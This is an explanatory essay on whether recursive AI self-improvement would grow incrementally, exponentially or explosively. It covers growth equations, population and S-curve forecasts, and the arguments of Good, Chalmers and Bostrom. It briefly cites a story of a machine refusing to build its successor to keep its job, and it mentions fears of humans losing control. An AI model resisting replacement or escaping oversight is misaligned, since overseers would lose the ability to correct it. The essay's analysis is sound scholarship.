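# Whether self-improving AI would progress exponentially or incrementally, and the hopes and fears each view supports

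## What it means for AI to improve AI

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. The subject stayed largely speculative for decades because machines did so little of the work, but by 2026 they did a good deal of it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given a similar figure for its own code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article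 from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an outside estimate reported by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

If AI does more of the work of building AI, progress could speed up, hold its pace or slow down. Better AI means more and faster research, which ought to lead to still better AI. But discoveries may get harder to make once researchers have made the easy ones, and whatever part of the work AI cannot do may end up limiting how fast the rest can go. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reduce the question to how much a given improvement in one generation of models improves the next, which they call the core feedback loop. They add that the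 strength of this link is hard to estimate because it depends on many inputs, any of which can limit it.

### The inputs to AI progress

Companies build large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then uses trial and reward to teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in a December 2026 article (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Five inputs largely determine how good the model is.

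Training compute is the computing power used to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, and it takes a large share of the total. In 2024, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, while the rest went to training that did not directly shape a public product.

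Algorithms are the designs and methods that turn computing power into capability. Researchers track them through algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from a 1.5-fold to a tenfold gain a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the development process each estimate covers. Data means the text used for pretraining and the problems and practice environments used for reinforcement learning. The border between data and algorithms is blurry, and the researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Researchers and engineers choose the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

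AI can now supply much of the last of these inputs, research labor. An AI agent, a model that can run code and complete a task over many steps, needs only chips to run, so a company can use computing power to add something like extra staff. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue.

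Through that labor, AI also contributes to algorithms, and it has begun to contribute data. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, describes a method called STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a filter removes the poor attempts, and the model trains on the rest. In another method, Absolute Zero, a model invents its own problems and checks the answers by running code. These methods work best when a machine can check the answers.

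Computing power is the input that AI supplies least. AI can help design chips. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, proposed a circuit that Google has built into the next generation of its AI processor. But somebody still has to manufacture the processors and find the electricity to run them. More efficient algorithms get more out of the existing supply but don't add to it.

### Four meanings of one phrase

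Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process, as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) points out. People use the phrase for at least four things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

In a loose sense, recursive self-improvement means AI that helps people build better AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term to AI that helps speed up AI research, and OpenAI has written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. So loose a definition excludes very little. Cunningham and colleagues observe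 that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement.

An AI tool can be useful without taking over the work. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. A year later, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai (吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*).

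**AI that does most research tasks.** The "less than 1 percent" comes from a six-level scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, a person sets a high-level goal, the AI does most of the work from end to end, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions. In an example from Anthropic, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer hands Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up the result.

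By August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in this way, and it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, and people still decided what to build. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective. OpenAI shows a similar pattern. It announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". According to 吕, the intern's weakest point is deciding what to do.

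**AI that builds its successor without people.** Anthropic uses this sense, describing a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Axios reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. People could still oversee such a system, since a company could in principle hand over all of the research and keep the power to inspect each new model and stop the process. Kaplan specifically warns against recursive self-improvement "without human oversight".

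Even if AI improves AI without human help, capability would not necessarily run away. In a hypothetical example, a system designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor manages a 5 percent improvement, the next one 2.5 percent, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Even if this loop never stops, capability levels off about 21 percent above the original. In the models that Cunningham and colleagues build, full automation of AI research does not cause an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, or if some scarce input blocks the loop.

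An **intelligence explosion** usually means a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI's own research. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Most people who talk about an explosion mean a rise that is very fast but finite. A related idea that is easier to test is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising even if the supply of people, chips and money stays fixed.

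Progress can speed up a great deal while people are still involved, so these four meanings are not quite successive steps toward runaway improvement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that a risk report from Anthropic overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If researchers choose the directions and agents do the rest, each researcher can steer far more work than before.

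Progress could speed up even without AI researchers, because better models earn more money, which buys more chips to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their analysis and find that it could produce an acceleration by itself if it were strong enough. The acceleration would be self-sustaining in the sense above only if chips and money are treated as part of the loop and the supply of chips is not held fixed. This is one reason two people can disagree about whether the same forecast describes self-improvement.

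All of this assumes that a better AI system is also a better AI researcher, an assumption Liu and colleagues warn against. They separate the agent, which performs tasks, from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to the agent. If a company used one fixed training method to produce a series of better agents, only the agents would improve. A model can get better at drafting contracts, for instance, without getting better at choosing which training experiment to run next. Improvement is fully recursive only when the gains reach the improver, and a gain in one round does not guarantee another in the next.

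### Two measures of capability

Much of the evidence about the pace of progress comes in one of two units.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. For a sense of scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

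METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. When Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 can do 12-hour tasks, it means the model succeeds about half the time on work that would take a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model runs for 12 hours or that its results are reliable.

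### The range of views

People disagree about what growth curve recursive self-improvement would follow, and each of the three main possibilities has both optimists and pessimists. Under incremental growth, progress continues but at a falling percentage rate. Under steady exponential growth, the percentage rate is constant, so each doubling takes the same time. Under accelerating growth, the percentage rate rises.

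| Growth curve | What people hope | What people fear |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Governments and societies get time to adapt while today's AI spreads through the economy | Cures and wealth arrive late, and harms build up too gradually to provoke a response |
| Steady exponential | Small teams come to do the work of very large organizations, on a schedule that others can plan for | The same leverage serves surveillance and mass manipulation |
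| Accelerating | Science and medicine advance by decades within a few years | Safeguards fall behind and people lose control of the systems |

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, belongs at the bottom right. He expects research to get faster as AI does more of it, and he told Fortune that pursuing this is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Technology executives in the same article look forward to advances in science and medicine from the same process. *RSI Is the New AGI* argues that AI that manages its own improvement is still distant, and that developers should meanwhile improve the underlying technology as quickly as possible.

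Anthropic expects the supply of computing power to largely set the pace once AI systems build their own successors, which leaves open whether progress would be exponential or incremental. It is also unsure whether to be hopeful. The models might be aligned (disposed to act as their makers intend) well enough to solve safety problems that people have not solved. Or the rare misbehavior of today's models might compound over generations until people lose control of the models.

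## Incremental, exponential and faster than exponential growth

One equation produces most of the growth curves that people expect from recursive self-improvement. Let A stand for the level of AI capability, on whatever scale someone has chosen to measure it. In a feedback loop, the speed of progress depends on the level already reached, and the usual way to write this is

dA/dt = k·A^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p sets the strength of the feedback and determines the shape of the curve.

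When p is 0, the speed doesn't depend on A, so A grows in a straight line. When p is between 0 and 1, doubling A raises the speed but doesn't double it, so the yearly gains get bigger while the percentage growth rate falls. Growth is incremental in both cases. When p is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. Growth is then called singular, because A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

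Suppose the starting level is 100. Adding 10 a year gives 200 after ten years. Adding 10 percent a year gives about 259, because each year's 10 percent applies to a larger base. If the yearly gain itself rises, from 10 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the second and so on up to 100 percent in the tenth, the level reaches about 6,700. This growth is accelerating, but it isn't singular, because the level would still be finite even after a thousand years. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) uses a similar example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with monthly gains of 10, 20 and 30 percent, to warn that rising growth rates don't by themselves imply a singularity.

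Growth reaches a singularity only if its doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Suppose p is 2 and A starts at 100, growing at first by 10 percent a year. The first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and the third takes fifteen months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many would take forever.

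A narrow middle ground lies between these two cases. If dA/dt = A log A, each doubling is quicker than the last, but the doubling times shrink only about as fast as the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum has no limit. A then grows double exponentially, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. This growth eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord's general test is to add up the time A needs to pass through every level, however high. Growth is singular only if that total is finite. People who use only the power equation can miss the middle ground, because every p above 1 in that equation gives a singularity. Ord thinks the middle ground is much wider in models that include the time each round of improvement takes.

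Real processes usually run into limits. The simplest equation with a limit is the logistic, dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/L), where L is the ceiling. While A is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches L, that term shrinks and growth slows toward zero, which gives the curve its S shape.

Every curve in the table starts at 100 and initially grows at a rate of 10 a year. Growth is continuous, so the exponential curve reaches 272 after 10 years, instead of the 259 that comes from adding 10 percent once a year.

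| Curve | Equation | Percentage growth rate | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | p = 0 | Falls | 200 |
| Quadratic | p = 1/2 | Falls | 225 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | k·A·(1 − A/L) | Falls to zero | 252 |
| Exponential | p = 1 | Constant | 272 |
| Double exponential | k·A log A | Rises | 305 |
| Hyperbolic | p = 1.5 | Rises | 400 (infinite in year 20) |
| Hyperbolic | p = 2 | Rises | Infinite |

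Small differences in p matter a great deal in the long run. The singularity arrives after 100 years if p is 1.1 and never arrives if p is 1. But most of these curves lie close together over the first few years, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

### "Exponential or incremental"

Popular accounts often present only two options, exponential and incremental progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) wrote that a quantity growing exponentially is repeatedly multiplied by a constant factor "rather than just being added to incrementally". Business Insider quotes his best-known illustration, in which 30 steps of one reach 30, while 30 doublings reach a billion.

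Growth can be both incremental and exponential, so the contrast between them is misleading, even though the arithmetic is right. Exponential growth means growing by the same percentage in each period, and that percentage can be small. At 1 percent a year, doubling takes about 70 years. A company that releases a slightly better model every month could be improving exponentially without ever making a large jump, as long as the percentage gain didn't shrink.

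"Exponential" is also used for growth that is much faster than exponential. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista, in *faltan dos anos para el fin del mundo*, describes a formula in which world population grows "exponentially" toward infinity by 2026, but exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. *Appendix L*, a historian's critique of Kurzweil, argues that exponential growth is unsustainable and gives the example of progress that doubles in 14 years, then in another seven, and so on. On that schedule, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years. This is a good objection to growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date, but it doesn't apply to exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time.

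Kurzweil himself claims that progress is faster than exponential. His law of accelerating returns holds that each stage of technology provides the tools for the next, so the rate of progress keeps rising. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, and a new method takes over. As evidence, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using data on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth.

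Kurzweil's most famous figure, however, requires only ordinary exponential growth. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the century contains ten years at twice the original rate, ten at four times and so on, which adds up to 20,460 years.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the double exponential in two ways. Both start with the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to this knowledge, and the knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds that society devotes exponentially growing resources to computing, which makes the growth double exponential. If those resources stayed flat, growth would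 be only exponential, so the acceleration sustains itself only if better computers generate the money for it.

In the other derivation, the acceleration comes from the feedback loop itself. Kurzweil assumes a network effect, in which each piece of knowledge becomes more valuable as the total grows, and this adds a term of the form W log W. He notes that any power of W above 1 would instead give a mathematical singularity, but he rejects that possibility because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. His "Singularity" is a period when progress looks vertical to human observers while its rate stays finite.

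The evidence for this curve is thin, because three doubling times are too few to distinguish a double exponential from a hyperbola. A shortage of matter and energy would eventually stop either kind of growth.

### How the measure changes the curve

The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. A chess player's Elo rating, for example, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 40 points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent improve exponentially, by about 26 percent a year. Ord points out that papers have described chess AI as improving "only linearly" when they could just as well have called the improvement exponential.

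The same progress can be correctly described as incremental by one measure and exponential by another. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposes that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly while computer speed grows exponentially. General measures of AI capability have the same problem, because whether growth looks incremental or exponential depends on the measure chosen.

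Moravec next supposes that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed and knowledge then go to infinity on the same date. Knowledge grows more slowly, as the logarithm of speed, but when speed grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

Ord generalizes this by calling two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If growth is singular on one measure, it is singular on every similar measure, with the same date. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the measure. Taking logarithms turns a double exponential into an exponential, and an exponential into a straight line. A claim that AI progress is "faster than exponential" therefore means little without a stated measure, whereas a claim that progress is heading for a singularity holds across many measures.

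The same progress can be incremental on one measure and faster than exponential on another, because some measures have a maximum. If an AI makes one mistake in every ten hours of work, and developers reduce its error rate at a steady pace that will bring it to zero in ten years, the average time between mistakes is ten hours at the start, 20 hours after five years, 100 hours after nine, and infinite after ten. The time between mistakes grows hyperbolically even though the error rate falls in a straight line. The singularity in this curve is just the point at which reliability reaches 100 percent.

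An infinite time horizon would be what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between mistakes. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability at any length. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. A time horizon that rises sharply is evidence of rapid improvement on those tasks, but even an infinite one would not show that intelligence had exploded.

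### A population curve that ran to infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a growth curve to human population in a *Science* paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Because their fit came with a date, it is a good test of how far such curves can be trusted. The three researchers reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running short of resources. Recursive self-improvement involves the same kind of feedback, with AI systems in place of people.

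They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the resulting formula for population as 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until late 2026. In the growth equation, this makes p almost exactly 2. The fit was close, with a typical error of about 7 percent across nearly two thousand years. The three also calculated that Napoleon, using only the data of his own time, could have predicted the 2026 date to within 30 years.

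The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the real margin of error was five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Newsweek (Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Von Foerster also didn't expect an infinite population. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, the paper suggested that some form of control would limit the population. But the curve was serious work, and its predictions held up well for a long time. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994.

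The formula's results then diverged widely from the population figures. For 1 July 2026 the formula gives about 480 billion people, while the projected figure was 8.30 billion, with growth of 0.83 percent a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

World population growth began to slow much earlier than the population total suggested. The growth rate peaked in 1963, at just over 2 percent a year, and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The formula required the rate to keep rising, to almost 3 percent by 1993. The mechanism behind the forecast therefore began to fail three years after publication, but the population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, and that lead hid the failure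 for another three decades. In AI, too, a change of course may appear in the growth rate before it appears in the level, so both are worth watching.

Refitting the curve also helped keep it in use. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still found no clear departure from the formula, but by then the date at which the curve reached infinity had moved to about 2040. Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, describes an earlier analysis that obtained plausible curves for 2030, 2040 and 2050 by adjusting the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit even with a date around 2100. Since the curve can match past data with dates 70 years apart, a good fit is weak support for any one date.

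Yakovenko uses a better test. He plots one divided by the population, which makes hyperbolic growth appear as a straight line falling toward zero. With data up to 2023, he finds that the line is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000 and, if extended, would reach zero in 2030, when the population would be infinite. After 2000 the data bend away from that line. Before 1700 growth was much slower and followed a different curve. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. On this account, population growth did not follow a single law over the whole two thousand years, even if one formula summarizes it well.

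Forecasts of when world population will peak also disagree. Yakovenko forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of a singularity. He fitted a World Bank series that runs slightly lower than the UN-based series used by Statistics Times, which had already reached that number in 2025. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A study by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author puts it at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The forecast dates are more than 50 years apart, even though growth has been slowing for six decades and the data are far better than any available on AI.

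*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* takes the failure of the forecast that population would grow to infinity as a hopeful sign for AI too. But population growth slowed because of decisions about family size, which no one could have predicted from the growth curve alone. The failed forecast is a reason to distrust extrapolation to infinity, but it gives no reason to think that AI progress would slow down at a convenient point.

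### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

A common reply to forecasts of explosive growth is that every exponential turns out to be the start of an S-curve. This is probably true of any physical process, but it helps little with prediction, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where growth will level off.

Suppose two logistic curves start at 100 with k at 10 percent a year, one with a ceiling of 10,000 and the other with a ceiling of one million. After ten years the first has reached 267 and the second 272. Although the ceilings differ by a factor of 100, the values differ by less than 2 percent, so even a small measurement error would hide the difference.

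*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why early data reveal little about where an S-curve, or sigmoid, will level off. The curve combines a growth term with a damping term that slows it. Early data reveal the growth rate but little about the damping, and late data do the reverse. More precise measurement doesn't always help. If the damping begins only when the curve is halfway to its ceiling, growth up to that point is perfectly exponential, and even unlimited, error-free data from before then could not reveal the ceiling.

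Fitting a standard S-curve by computer will still produce a ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, also warns of a bias towards curves that flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, which noisier data make worse. Forecasters who use S-curves therefore tend to predict that the slowdown is about to begin.

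Oil is the classic case of a peak predicted too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasts put the peak in the near future, but production kept rising. Similarly, a paper published in July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections in all. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that total.

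An S-curve is easier to forecast when its ceiling is known from the start, as with a test whose maximum score is 100 percent. Open-ended capability has no known ceiling. Even if one method levels off, under Kurzweil's argument about successive methods, the overall trend could continue with the next one.

It is just as hard to confirm an explosion from its early stages. Ord shows that whether growth is singular depends on the whole relationship between speed and level, including levels nobody has reached yet. Strong feedback over a limited range is some evidence for an explosion, and weak feedback is some evidence against one, but growth that is slow in one stretch can speed up in the next. A hyperbola, like an exponential, may also fit the early part of a curve very well before some limit slows growth. If that limit is high enough, capability could still rise by many orders of magnitude before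 reaching it.

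## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The original argument that AI would start a strong feedback loop takes up one paragraph of a 1965 paper. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In numbered steps, his argument is:

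1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than any person could.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step is only implicit in the paper, as Ord notes. The philosopher David Chalmers fills in the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, it can't be better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

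This works as long as a more intelligent machine is always a better designer, but it doesn't establish how much better each machine is than the last. If each gain is half the size of the one before, as in the earlier example, capability levels off even though every machine is more capable than the one that designed it.

In 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He wrote that if anyone could build such a machine, it could probably be made ultraintelligent at double the cost. He gave no evidence for that ratio, although his argument depends on something like it.

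He also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

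### Equivalence, extension and amplification

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes human-level AI from AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and both from superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. **Equivalence.** There will be human-level AI before long.
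2. **Extension.** If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. **Amplification.** If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, which is much more cautious than most forecasts of an explosion. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation or active prevention is most likely to stop an explosion from happening. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing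 so would make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

For the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks because intelligence may have required extraordinary luck, and we would find ourselves on a planet where it evolved however unlikely that was. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers gave this argument a secondary role for that reason and rested the premise mainly on emulation.

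Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people get to human-level AI, because only some methods are easy to improve. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses, and a more accurate emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning is easier to improve, because developers can change the learning algorithm or train for longer. Since companies now build AI by machine learning, the premise looks fairly safe, unless human intelligence is close to the highest level possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to such a limit.

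Amplification is the controversial premise. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker could then design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. At that rate, intelligence would pass 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. The thesis only needs to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

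Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This shows at most that a small difference in ability can make a large difference in output. It doesn't show that the computer was a better designer than Turing, or that the next step would be as large. Chalmers later called the thesis the key issue and regretted that none of his commentators had focused on it.

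A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a good way to test the argument. A superteacher is someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the capacity of the human brain probably sets a limit. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that an argument of this form does not establish an intelligence explosion unless design ability compounds.

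Even if some ability compounds, it may not be one that people care about. AI could keep improving at programming without getting much better at curing diseases or making peace. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He expects that an AI that is superb at design could build other systems with the missing abilities, though he leaves open how strongly design ability is linked to the others.

### From better machines to faster progress

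Nothing in the argument so far implies acceleration. A gain of 10 percent per generation is steady exponential growth if each generation takes the same amount of time. With one generation a year, the hundredfold improvement would take 49 years.

The argument needs a further premise to show that machines able to design better machines will do so ever faster. Either each generation must take less time than the last, or each must bring a larger percentage gain. Chalmers quotes a version of the first premise from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, who later disowned its reliance on hardware trends. In that version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work. Once AI does the work, two years of work take one year on machines that are twice as fast, then six months, then three. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, infinitely many generations fit into four years,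 and the 49 needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence take just under four years.

Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or more intelligent without getting faster. He bases the "soon" in his own argument on the premise that advanced AI will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. But that speed advantage only shortens every generation by the same factor. For progress to keep accelerating, the hardware would have to keep getting faster, or the machines would have to find other ways to shorten the work.

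He also suggests that the gains might grow, because a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities could lead to intellectual breakthroughs that make the next increase much larger than 10 percent. Progress would then accelerate even if every generation took the same amount of time. This claim is stronger than the proportionality thesis, and his only support for it is the comparison with Turing.

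The word "will" also needs support, because a machine that can design its successor will do so only if it, or whoever controls it, wants the successor built and has the resources. Chalmers covers this with his condition about defeaters, so his conclusion is a statement of what would happen if nothing got in the way, more than a forecast.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the process as a continuous rate instead of a chain of machines:

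rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, calls the equation true by definition. The equation therefore can't predict anything until someone specifies how the two quantities change as the system improves.

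Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, analyzes two cases in which the system contributes to its own improvement, so optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential (p = 1 in the growth equation from the last section). If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth approaches a straight line (p = 0). Singular growth requires recalcitrance to fall. If it halved every time intelligence doubled, p would be 2.

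Benthall's claim that Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility of recalcitrance rising seems unfair. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise for several ways of increasing intelligence, including better diet, drugs and, eventually, brain emulation. He claims it will probably be low for AI at the critical time, because a project could buy far more hardware, or let a machine with human-level understanding read the whole internet. One missing insight might also make everything else work.

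Meanwhile, optimization power would rise as impressive results attracted money and talent. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. He concludes that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take minutes to days (a "fast" takeoff) or months to years ("moderate"), although he doesn't rule out a "slow" takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

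*Superintelligence 6* breaks this argument into ten steps and has to add three assumptions that the chapter doesn't state. The first is that progress stays rapid until the crossover. The second is that either this rapid progress is itself explosive or the crossover is close. The third is that recalcitrance doesn't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. The guide concludes that the argument doesn't hold.

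A company can improve its own tools and still be far from the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time. Google's next improvement then arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would become noticeable only if Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work. Employees at AI companies now use their companies' products for a much larger share of their work.

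Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance have held up less well. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter asked why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Language models have developed much as the commenter expected. Companies train them on enormous amounts of text from the start and have long been buying as much computing power as they can, so neither was left over to give the first human-level system a sudden boost.

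### Returns on reinvested thinking

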